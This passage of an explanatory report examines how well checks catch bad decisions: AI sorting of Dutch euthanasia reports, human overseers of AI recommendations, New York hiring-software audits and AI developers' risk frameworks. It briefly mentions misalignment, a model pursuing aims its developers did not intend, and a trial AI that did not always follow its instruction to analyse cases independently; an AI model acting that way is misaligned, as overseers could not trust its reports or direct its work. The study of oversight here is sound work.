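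The simplest was a word-based classifier, which learned which words and short phrases tended to appear with each verdict. The researchers repeatedly trained it on nine tenths of the reports and tested it on the rest. They also tried BART, a fairly small language model trained to judge whether a conclusion follows from a text, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Neither was specifically trained on euthanasia cases.

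| Method | Breaches found, out of 16 | False alarms, out of 56 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "compliant" | 0 | 0 | 78% |
| Word-based classifier | 11 | 0 | 93.1% |
| BART | 10 | 3 | 88% |
| GPT-4 | 16 | 0 | 100% |

The word-based classifier was 93.1% accurate, but it missed 5 of the 16 breaches, and even labelling every case compliant would have been 78% accurate. The classifier's sensitivity, the share of breaches it caught, was 69%. With so few breaches, the true figure could be anywhere from about 44% to 86%.

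GPT-4's perfect score shows that it can recognise the conclusion a report argues for, but not that it can judge a case. A committee writes its report to justify a verdict it has already reached, so GPT-4 did not have to work out the verdict itself.

The wording of the question also mattered. The researchers first asked GPT-4 whether "everyone" agreed that the euthanasia was justified, and it answered "no" for every contested case. This was arguably correct, because someone had disagreed in each of those cases. When they asked whether "the committee" agreed, GPT-4 got all 72 right. The researchers could tell that the first wording had failed because they knew the verdicts, but a committee with an undecided case would have no verdict to check the answer against.

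Today's models are much more capable than GPT-4, but even a perfect score on these reports would prove no more than GPT-4's results did. A better test would use the original files, without the verdicts. Spitale and colleagues suggest moving in this direction and stress that they did not set out to replace the committees. Such a test would have few breaches to draw on, however. The committees found 13 in 2022 and 7 in 2025, so even a decade of files might contain only about a hundred breaches.

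### Sorting 10,000 invented cases

Breaches made up 22% of the reports in the experiment but only 0.06% of the cases the Dutch committees assessed in 2025. To see why this difference matters, suppose a committee receives 10,000 cases, 100 of which contain a real breach. Software flags 69% of the breaches, matching the word-based classifier's sensitivity, and wrongly flags 5% of the sound cases, an assumed rate close to BART's 3 in 56.

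| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real breach | 69 | 31 | 100 |
| No breach | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 564 | 9,436 | 10,000 |

Only 12% of the flagged cases contain a breach. The software classifies 94.7% of all cases correctly. A program that labelled every case compliant would be correct 99% of the time but would find no breaches. If there were only 10 real breaches, the software would find about 7 and still raise about 500 false alarms.

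The committees could probably cope with the false alarms, since the software flags 5.6% of the files and Dutch secretaries already classify 4.7% as raising questions. Deciding what to do with the other 9,436 files is harder. Leaving them unread would save a great deal of work but miss 31 breaches. Committee members may find some of those breaches if they read all the files as carefully as before, but then the software would save them no time.

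### What an AI reviewer could add

The committees' workload of more than 600 files per member in 2025 is still a good argument for AI. Software could read every file in full, including the specialists' letters at the back, and would not get tired. It could also make review more consistent, and the committees could test this by giving it the same file twice with only the patient's region or age changed.

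Some useful checks require no value judgment. For example, consultants sometimes fail to record whether they spoke to the patient alone. Software could flag the omission on the day the file arrives and send the consultant a query, which would be much easier than having a busy committee chase every missing answer.

Software could also compare thousands of files. It might find that one doctor describes ten patients' suffering in the same words, or that doctors now accept suffering as unbearable when they would have refused the request ten years ago. A person would still have to decide whether such a pattern was a problem. Finding the second pattern would also require records of refused requests, which the committees do not have.

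Spitale and colleagues also trained an older model, GPT-3.5, on the published reports and had it write 50 fictional cases. They judged 30 plausible and 10 implausible, including one that brought greenhouse gases into a discussion of brain death. The other 10 broke off at the model's length limit. This part of the experiment may prove more useful than the sorting. Current models could write far better cases, and with expert help the committees could use them to produce complete files with known faults, mix these with real files and measure how many faults their members noticed. They could test any proposed software in the same way.

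### What it would inherit

Software that learns from past verdicts will also learn the committees' mistakes. If the committees detected 20% of real breaches, their archive would record the other 80% as compliant, and software that reproduced every verdict would miss them too. Its measured accuracy would still be 100%, because researchers would be marking it against the same verdicts.

Past verdicts also go out of date. Software trained on cases from before July 2025 would not apply the committees' thirty-minute rule for the two euthanasia drugs. The committees could add that rule. Training the software to judge whether suffering is unbearable would be harder, because the committees have written little about that, and their verdicts show only that a doctor's view was reasonable.

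A more capable model would still be limited to the file. It could detect a contradiction between the consultant's report and the doctor's, but if both doctors missed the pressure from the widow's son, the file would not show it. Van Kolfschooten also worries that analysis by algorithm could reduce a person's circumstances to data points. A similar criticism applies to the present procedure, because its reviewers never meet the patient either, but they can at least invite the doctor to an interview when something is unclear.

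Doctors can use AI too. A clear, lengthy explanation helps a doctor avoid a finding of breach, and until recently writing one took some thought. A language model can now write one in minutes, even for a doctor who gave the decision very little thought. If many doctors do this, a well-argued file will be weaker evidence of a careful decision, whether a person or an AI reviews it.

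## Do people who approve AI recommendations correct the wrong ones?

Organisations that use AI for serious decisions often have a person approve each recommendation before it takes effect. Like the second assessor in assisted dying, this overseer is meant to catch errors in the first assessment. To be useful, she must override wrong recommendations more often than right ones. She corrects no errors by approving everything, and overriding at random would mostly add new ones.

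### What European law asks of an overseer

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, at least two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

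These duties do not apply yet. For uses such as hiring and credit scoring, they start on 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company that starts using hiring software in November 2027 could keep it for years without meeting Article 14.

Article 14 gives the overseer the means to correct the AI but does not specify how to check that she does. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check. Auditors could turn Article 14 into a checklist, with items such as whether the system has a stop button and whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias. A company could tick every item and still have an overseer who never notices an error. Auditors could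 instead test whether overseers detect faulty outputs, which costs much more.

The Act may also be wrong to put the duty on providers. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that this focus neglects one cause of automation bias, the context in which people use a system. For example, the maker of a credit-scoring system can put a warning on the screen, but the bank decides how long its staff have to review each application.

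### What correction requires

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argued that most research shows people cannot reliably protect others from an algorithm's errors and biases. He also argued that a false belief in oversight does harm, because it makes officials too comfortable adopting algorithms and lets vendors and policymakers escape responsibility when the algorithms do damage.

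Suppose a bank employee has to approve an AI's recommendation to refuse a loan. She needs time to look at the application and enough knowledge of lending to recognise a mistake. She also needs information of her own, perhaps from talking to the applicant, because otherwise she can only reread what the AI has processed. She must have the authority to reverse the recommendation and must not suffer for using it. If approval takes one click but an override takes a page of explanation and a talk with her manager, she will probably override less often than she should.

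In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) likewise say that an overseer must be able to recognize when to intervene and have the control to do so. They warn that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for harm they cannot prevent. The Dutch euthanasia consultant meets some of these conditions unusually well because she is independent and sees the patient herself, but she has no power to stop the first doctor.

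### Recruiters and lenders with a biased adviser

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the largest experiments on this question, run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw twelve pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals earned more if they chose people who had done well.

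About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received advice from a "generic" AI, which took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans. The rest received advice from a "fair" AI, which ignored both. The researchers told both groups that received advice how their AI worked, and told those using the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

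Despite this warning, the professionals were not measurably more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Without AI, they somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI, which also led them to discriminate against Italians.

However, the professionals did not follow either AI blindly. Even when its grades for two applicants differed by two points, they chose the one with the better grade only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore attribute the results to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than to automation bias. Most of the professionals would have earned more by always following the AI's recommendation. They overrode it partly to suit their own preferences, including discriminatory ones.

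A low rate of agreement with an AI therefore doesn't prove that oversight is good. Suppose a biased AI always recommends the man over the woman, and recruiters who would otherwise choose the man half the time follow its recommendation 55% of the time. In 10,000 such choices, they would pick the man 5,500 times instead of 5,000, even though each recruiter could point to dozens of occasions on which she had overruled the AI.

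The stakes in this experiment were a few euros. A recruiter who has to work with the person she hires may take more care, but she may also have less time. In interviews afterwards, thirteen of the professionals said they wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been correct, without which few overseers can improve.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

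Medical experiments can measure correction more directly because most of their questions have a right answer. In the most informative recent experiment (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*), 46 doctors answered 736 questions about skin disease, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

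That is a clear benefit, but it mostly reflects how often the AI was right. The published counts imply that the AI was wrong on 92 of the 736 occasions. The doctors had answered 48 of these correctly on their own, but only 31 (about a third of the 92) after seeing the AI's answer. They also gave a wrong final answer on 67 of the 644 occasions when the AI was right. As overseers, they therefore introduced about twice as many errors as they corrected, and the AI alone would have scored higher, at 87.5%.

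Sources made the doctors better at accepting good advice but worse at rejecting bad advice. When a doctor's own answer was right and the AI's was wrong, she kept hers in 23 of 25 cases if she thought that none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if she thought that at least one did. These numbers are small, but they suggest that an explanation can inform an overseer and also make her less likely to reject wrong advice. *AI Consilium*, a 2026 paper on AI second opinions, reports a similar result from a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

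Training people to use AI does not seem to be enough to make them correct its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the doctors were given sound recommendations, and the other half were given recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% in the second. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound recommendations, it was right in only about 62% of the cases with flawed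 ones.

The largest effect comes from an older study of 27 radiologists, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found a smaller effect among clinicians who used AI support to diagnose autism in children.

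| Task | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Skin disease | 90% | 34% |
| Written cases in Pakistan | 90.5% | about 62% |
| Mammograms, inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Mammograms, very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Autism in children | 62.5% | 40.0% |

Difficult cases account for some of these gaps, because an AI tends to err on cases that doctors would also find difficult without it. In the study of skin disease, the doctors' unaided accuracy on the questions that the AI got wrong was only 52%. The advice lowered it to 34%, and only that fall, rather than the whole gap in the table, is due to the advice. Difficulty is a less likely explanation in the mammogram and Pakistani studies, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves.

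One recent trial suggests the opposite. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists who used AI to examine lung tissue lost accuracy in only 0.6% of observations and adopted an AI error in 0.2%. But these are shares of all observations, and the AI was presumably right in most of them. If it erred in, say, 2% of observations, the pathologists would have adopted about a tenth of its errors, which would still be much better than the radiologists did. It is hard to tell from such totals whether a good AI and a familiar task make people better overseers or simply leave them fewer errors to catch.

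Green's first claim needs some qualification, because people do correct some of an AI's errors, and doctors often do better with AI than without it. But the newer evidence shows that overseers regularly let through errors they would have avoided on their own, which supports him on the point that matters for a safeguard.

### Insurance denials in 1.2 seconds

In these experiments the overseers had at least a few minutes for each decision. By contrast, the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months with the help of software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the software was simple sorting technology rather than AI, and that it checked bills only after treatment, so it didn't prevent anyone from getting care.

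Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so those doctors could hardly have corrected the software's mistakes, whatever kind of software it was. A law requiring a doctor's signature on each denial would have changed nothing, because the denials already had one.

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns decisions with more serious consequences. The company's algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home. Deciding whether a patient should get another two weeks there requires both a prediction of her recovery and a value judgment about how much extra recovery, or how much safety if she is frail and lives alone, justifies the cost.

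The families of former patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, accusing it of using a flawed program to deny care to older patients and of disciplining employees who departed from the program's estimates. *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* (Payerchin, 2023) reports that the case could involve thousands of people in 21 states. If the second accusation is true, employees were formally allowed to disagree with the program but risked discipline for doing so. UnitedHealth denies that the algorithm makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide that helps staff and families plan care.

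According to *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026), the plaintiffs also allege that patients won more than 90% of appeals against claim denials and more than 80% of appeals against refusals to authorise care in advance. Some social media posts wrongly call this a "90% error rate" for the algorithm. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate on appeal does not give the error rate across all denials. If the company issues 1,000 denials, ten patients appeal and nine win, at least nine denials were wrong, but the true number could be nine or nine hundred. Likewise, the seven breaches that the Dutch euthanasia committees found in 2025 do not show how many occurred. Even so, a high reversal rate suggests that the first review was poor, because staff who looked closely at each case before denying it should have caught many of the errors found on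 appeal.

In March 2026, a federal judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about nH Predict. The case has survived a major challenge, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), and was still unresolved in late September. The documents may show how long employees spent on each case and how often they disagreed with the algorithm, which would be better evidence about oversight than the appeals.

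### What might make overseers better

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) found no overall advantage in having doctors give their own opinion before they saw the AI's. This order is often proposed for overseers because it gives them something to compare the AI's advice with. Among the 70 American doctors tested, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be chance. The doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better on final diagnoses and next steps.

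Deciding first may still be a useful safeguard. The AI in the trial scored at least as well as either group of doctors, so relying on it more would tend to raise their scores. To test whether deciding first protects against bad advice, a trial should deliberately include some, and this one did not. Whatever its effect on accuracy, deciding first also leaves a record of what the overseer thought, so a company can later see how often the AI changed her mind, and in which direction.

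In the trial, the doctors who decided before consulting the AI then pasted their answers into it. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it did not always do so. If an AI's second opinion leans towards the doctor's first one, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right than it seems.

Expertise in the task helps more clearly. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, although they still accepted many. A breast imaging simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, also found that more senior trainees were much less prone to automation bias, but it included only about twenty residents. Organisations that hope to save money by having junior staff check an AI's work may therefore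 miss more of its errors.

So far, the case for written reasons rests mostly on argument. In their full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues recommend giving users a way to justify overrides, guidance on when to override, and regular monitoring of outcomes, but they did not test whether written justifications improve decisions. Asking for reasons only when someone disagrees with the AI makes agreement the easier choice. Asking for a one-sentence reason in a random sample of all cases would avoid this, although an overseer could have a language model write it.

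### Planting errors on purpose

An organisation can test how vigilant its overseers are by adding faulty recommendations to their usual work and counting how many they override. The doctors in Pakistan in effect took such a test. Airports test X-ray screeners in a similar way, by sometimes adding an image of a weapon to the scan of a harmless bag.

Suppose that a bank mixes 100 faulty loan recommendations into a year's work and its staff correct 34 of them. Their sensitivity is then about 34%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 25% to 44%. If the staff also corrected 50 genuine errors that year, the bank can estimate how many the AI made:

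genuine errors = genuine errors corrected ÷ sensitivity = 50 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 147

Nearly 100 wrong recommendations would have gone through. Because the sensitivity is uncertain, the total number of wrong recommendations, including those caught, could be from about 115 to 200. Without the planted errors, the bank would know only that the total was at least 50.

Assisted dying review has no such estimate of what share of faulty cases it catches, but the Dutch committees could get one by reviewing invented files with known faults. This would work for faults that leave traces in a file, such as a consultation that took place too late. It would not work for pressure on a patient that her doctor had not noticed, because the file would look the same as a sound one.

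Planted errors may be easier to spot than genuine ones, in which case the test would overstate how many errors staff catch. Errors are also rare in ordinary work, and people who have seen 500 sound recommendations in a row may stop checking. A test with errors in half of the cases, like the one in Pakistan, cannot measure that effect. The bank must also count how often its staff override sound recommendations, since someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error. It must remove the faulty recommendations before they affect a real applicant.

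Staff may resent these tests or learn to recognise them. However, if they know that tests happen but not when, some will probably read more carefully, so the tests would improve oversight as well as measure it.

### When there is no right answer

Someone who plants an error has to know that it is one. This is easy with a misread income or a wrong diagnosis, but much harder when the question is how many creditworthy people a bank should turn away to avoid one default.

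The Joint Research Centre's experiment contains a choice of this kind. When the researchers removed gender and nationality from the AI that gave lending advice, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 84.5%. An overseer could prefer either the more accurate AI or the one that treats men and women alike without making a factual mistake, although the law may forbid her to use the more accurate one. Langer and colleagues note that fairness has several definitions and that no system can satisfy all of them at once. An overseer who overrides an AI because she considers it unfair therefore has to choose a definition, and different overseers may choose different ones.

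When there is no right answer, the AI's advice can also determine the decision without anyone noticing. In a University of Washington experiment, people chose three of five job candidates, four of whom were equally qualified. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that their choices took on the racial bias of the AI's suggestions. A checker reviewing a single file could not have called it an error to pick one equally qualified candidate over another, because the bias appeared only across many choices.

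More vigilance would not solve this problem, because an overseer who resists the AI relies on her own values or her employer's instead. The professionals interviewed by the Joint Research Centre said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. Society may prefer the overseer's or the employer's values to the software's, but it has seldom chosen the overseer or the employer.

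A public rule can give part of a value question a right answer. If the law forbids lenders to consider nationality, a bank can plant AI recommendations that break the rule and count how many its staff reject. The legislature has then made the value judgment, and the staff only have to apply it. Where no such rule exists, the bank could have several staff members review the same applications without seeing each other's decisions. Their disagreements would show which decisions depend on the reviewer, though not which reviewer was right.

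An overseer may still be worth having in those cases. *Better together*, an article on human oversight and fairness in the AI Act, includes accountability and empathy in fairness, along with equal treatment. An applicant can explain to a person why her income fell last year and ask that person to defend the refusal. The overseer then needs time to listen and permission to change their mind, even if no test could show that the new decision was correct.

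## Do audits and impact assessments find harmful AI decisions?

An overseer who reviews one application at a time cannot see a bias that appears only across thousands. Impact assessments and audits examine the system as a whole.

### Two assessments and a framework

Canadian federal departments must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* before they automate an administrative decision. This questionnaire has 65 questions about risks and 41 about measures to reduce them. The department adds up its risk points, to a maximum of 169, and deducts 15% from the total if it has earned at least 80% of the points for risk reduction. The result puts the system in one of four levels, and the level determines safeguards such as peer review and the involvement of a person in each decision. The department answers the questions when design begins and again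 before launch, then publishes the final version.

Many of the questions are factual, such as whether the system uses personal information. Others require a value judgment, such as how seriously the system will affect people's dignity or economic interests. The department that wants the system answers these too, by picking an option from a list. If it does not know an answer, its instructions are to pick the lowest-scoring option, which makes the system look safer when the question is about risk.

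One completed form, Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, used an older version of the tool. It concerns software that predicts whether recalculating a person's unemployment benefit would change the amount, so that the department can close cases with no predicted change. The department wrote that, at worst, the software would wrongly close the case of someone entitled to more money. But it answered "No trade-offs" to the question about trade-offs between claimants' interests and the programme's objectives. It rated the effects on rights, dignity, health and economic interests as "little to no impact", and justified two of these ratings with the same paragraph about reducing the backlog. The system was rated Level 1, which required no peer review and no notice to claimants.

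The department planned random manual checks, and it recalculates a benefit if the claimant asks. But a claimant who does not know that software closed her case has little reason to ask. Someone had to decide whether faster service for most people justified underpaying a few, yet the department was able to complete the form by answering that there was nothing to decide. It did have to publish that answer, so outsiders can challenge it.

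Article 27 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act requires public bodies and private providers of public services to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use most kinds of high-risk AI. The duty also covers some lenders and insurers, but not an ordinary private employer that uses hiring software. The assessment describes how the organisation will use the system, whom this could affect, the risks to their rights, and the plans for human oversight and for reducing harm, but it has no score. The organisation then sends a completed template to a supervisory authority (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 27*).

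The value question is how much risk to people's rights is acceptable. Article 27 sets no limit, and the organisation must notify the authority but does not need its approval. A written answer could reveal more of the organisation's reasoning than a Canadian score does, or it could be as uninformative as the repeated paragraph about the backlog. Nobody can tell yet, because the Act's rules for high-risk systems have not started to apply.

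The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate.

### New York's bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by sex and race. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software.

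The auditor calculates what share of each group the software selects and compares it with the group that does best:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose the software selects 100 of 200 men and 70 of 200 women. The selection rates are 50% and 35%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.7. Under the four-fifths rule, American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer could publish the 0.7 and keep using the software, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

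### Employers who decide that the law does not apply

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that in autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers might, spending up to half an hour on each. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. The sample came mainly from firms that recruit graduates of one university, so other sectors may differ.

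The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. The law covers software only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same product and only one would need an audit. Each employer judges for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders cannot check. Of the 26 that replied to the researchers' questions, 23 said it did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because a missing audit could mean that the employer broke the law, is exempt, or has no such software.

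Flemish doctors left a similar gap when they regarded a fatal dose of morphine as symptom relief and did not report it. Researchers could estimate the number of unreported deaths from death certificates. No comparable list exists for hiring software, though the software companies' client lists might serve. The city could survey a random sample of clients about how recruiters use the scores, but it has no authority over software companies based elsewhere. Even for its own AI, the city relies on agencies to report their tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

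Employers also have a reason to keep a bad result private, because a rejected applicant could use it in a lawsuit. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits the students found were below 0.8, although auditors said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Selective publication would explain the difference, but the auditors' impressions could also be wrong.

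### Two reviews of the same 32 companies

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called that enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same set.

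If all 17 were real and included the one that the department had found, its sensitivity was at most:

1 ÷ 17 = 0.06, or 6%

Some of the 17 may not be violations. If only five were real, sensitivity would be up to 20%, which is still low for faults that a careful reader could find in a public document.

The department's poor result does not show that such faults are hard to find, because its staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department also relied on complaints, but three quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline never reached the department. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools. The interviews could also help with employers that say they are exempt, as long as they include employers that have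 not posted an audit.

### How a biased tool can get a good ratio

A published audit can follow all the rules and still miss bias. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed 116 audits that employers and software companies had published by November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. An audit that compares many small groups will often contain a low ratio by chance, so this does not mean that half of the tools discriminate.

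Missing data can also hide bias. Suppose software selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.84, while another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women whom the software rejected, the rate for women would be 42 out of 120, or 35%, and the ratio would be 0.7. Gerchick and colleagues applied this kind of worst case to the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants were spread across groups in the same proportions as the others. A few audits did not use real applicants, and some of these used randomly generated scores, which cannot show how the software treats people.

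The city's rules also let auditors combine data from different jobs and employers, which can make opposite biases cancel out:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Job B | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Both jobs | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 1.0 |

A milder version of this occurs in real hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about four million applications to 156 employers, all screened by software from one company, pymetrics. Across all jobs, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.9. But when the researchers tested each job separately, 10.6% had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those jobs. American employment guidelines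 already treat each job separately, so the city could fix this by requiring a ratio for every job with enough applicants.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authorities wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. Many had to repay their entire allowance, often tens of thousands of euros. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), the authorities used a risk model from 2013 to detect incorrect applications and possible fraud, and the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor.

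A bias audit could have found this by comparing how often the model flagged Dutch and foreign parents. It would probably have missed what made a false accusation so ruinous. Badly designed laws blurred the difference between fraud and a small mistake, and people rather than software decided how harshly to enforce them. NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023) quotes testimony that "Someone purposefully made that decision."

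Formal checks existed throughout. *Blind voor mens en recht* (Dutch House of Representatives, 2024), the parliamentary inquiry's report, concluded that officials had disregarded legal frameworks and failed to apply safeguards. Administrative courts knew how devastating the results were but did not protect the parents. The National Ombudsman had warned publicly about harsh fraud policy since 2010, but the government and parliament did too little in response. An auditor who found the bias but could not make anyone act might have achieved no more than the Ombudsman.

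The scandal became widely known in 2018, after journalists, a few members of parliament and a lawyer for some of the parents kept asking questions. They could learn from the parents what was missing from the files.

### Running the decision again

An auditor can also rerun an AI decision with one detail changed, such as the applicant's nationality, and repeat this with thousands of files. If the system's answers vary between runs, she needs to run each file several times.

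Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, tested the model that Rotterdam had used to choose welfare recipients for investigation and showed that it systematically singled out vulnerable groups. Getting access to the model took public records requests and months of negotiation. Rotterdam had already suspended the model in 2021, after a critical report by the city's own audit office, so audits can help stop a system when someone in power acts on their findings.

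Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics re-run 495 of its hiring models on 939 past applicants, as if each person had applied for every kind of job. This let them check whether different models rejected the same people, which no single employer could do. Every applicant got at least 52 recommendations, but the models did tend to reject the same people. An applicant would need about 25 applications to be 99.9% sure of at least one recommendation, compared with 10 if the models had judged independently.

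Changing one detail about an applicant and checking whether the score changes does not reveal every bias. The pymetrics models score people on how they play online games, and nothing in the games overtly indicates race. Changing an applicant's recorded race would therefore leave the score the same, although the results for some jobs differed by race. Auditors have to compare real outcomes between groups as well. They also need access to the system, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that New York's rules leave auditors to work out how to get it.

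There is less evidence that routine audits change systems. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York to comply with the law. This may have protected applicants, or it may have replaced a measurable bias with the unaudited bias of recruiters. The four-fifths rule seems to influence how companies build their software. Pymetrics tries to remove group differences from each model, and outside researchers it funded confirmed this for the seven models they inspected. That may be why its overall ratios were good, even though the ratios for some individual jobs fell short.

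### Which kind of fairness?

Suppose an audit has complete data and covers a single job. Of the 100 men and 100 women who apply, 50 men and 30 women would do the job well, because fewer of the women have had the training. Software that never made a mistake would select these 80 people, and the impact ratio for women would be 0.6. To reach 0.8, the employer could select ten more women who would not do the job well, or turn down 13 men who would.

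Someone who thinks fairness means treating equally qualified people alike will prefer the first result, while someone who thinks an employer should not pass on the effects of unequal training may prefer a higher ratio. An auditor can calculate how well the software meets either standard, but that does not show which standard is right. The facts may also be disputed, since "doing the job well" often means pleasing a manager, who may be biased.

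A passed audit therefore shows only that the software met a particular standard for particular groups. Local Law 144 covers sex and race but not age or disability, and it sets no standard that a tool must meet. One auditor still declared that tools had "passed", even when the auditor lacked demographic data for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. An employer can present such a verdict to a court or a customer, much as employers have cited their equal opportunity offices to judges.

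Publishing the ratios and letting applicants judge them, as New York does, would be a reasonable way to handle a disputed value if applicants could find the ratios. The students clicked through 19 pages on average and often still could not find an audit. Lawmakers could instead set a standard themselves, or require several measures side by side so that readers could see what an employer gave up to do well on one of them.

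Some of those measures would be hard to obtain. To learn how often the software rejects good applicants from each group, an employer would have to know how rejected applicants would have performed. The employer could find out by ignoring the software for a small random sample of applicants and hiring some of those the software would have rejected, but few employers are likely to volunteer to do that.

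## Can outsiders check an AI developer's own judgment of risk?

An auditor can count the people that hiring software rejects, but the companies that build the most capable AI models also have to judge dangers that have never occurred, such as a model helping someone start an epidemic. They explain how they will do this in a risk framework. Most of the evidence on whether a model is safe enough comes from the company that wants to use it.

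### From a named danger to a release

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, has had such a framework, called its Responsible Scaling Policy, since 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as voluntary. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy institute GovAI, such frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

Anthropic first names the dangers it will watch for. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers biological and chemical weapons, the automation of research, and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. For some dangers, the company sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it must take extra care. It then tests its models, adds safeguards and reports on the risk that remains.

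| Step | Example | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| Name a danger | A model could help someone make a biological weapon | Forecast |
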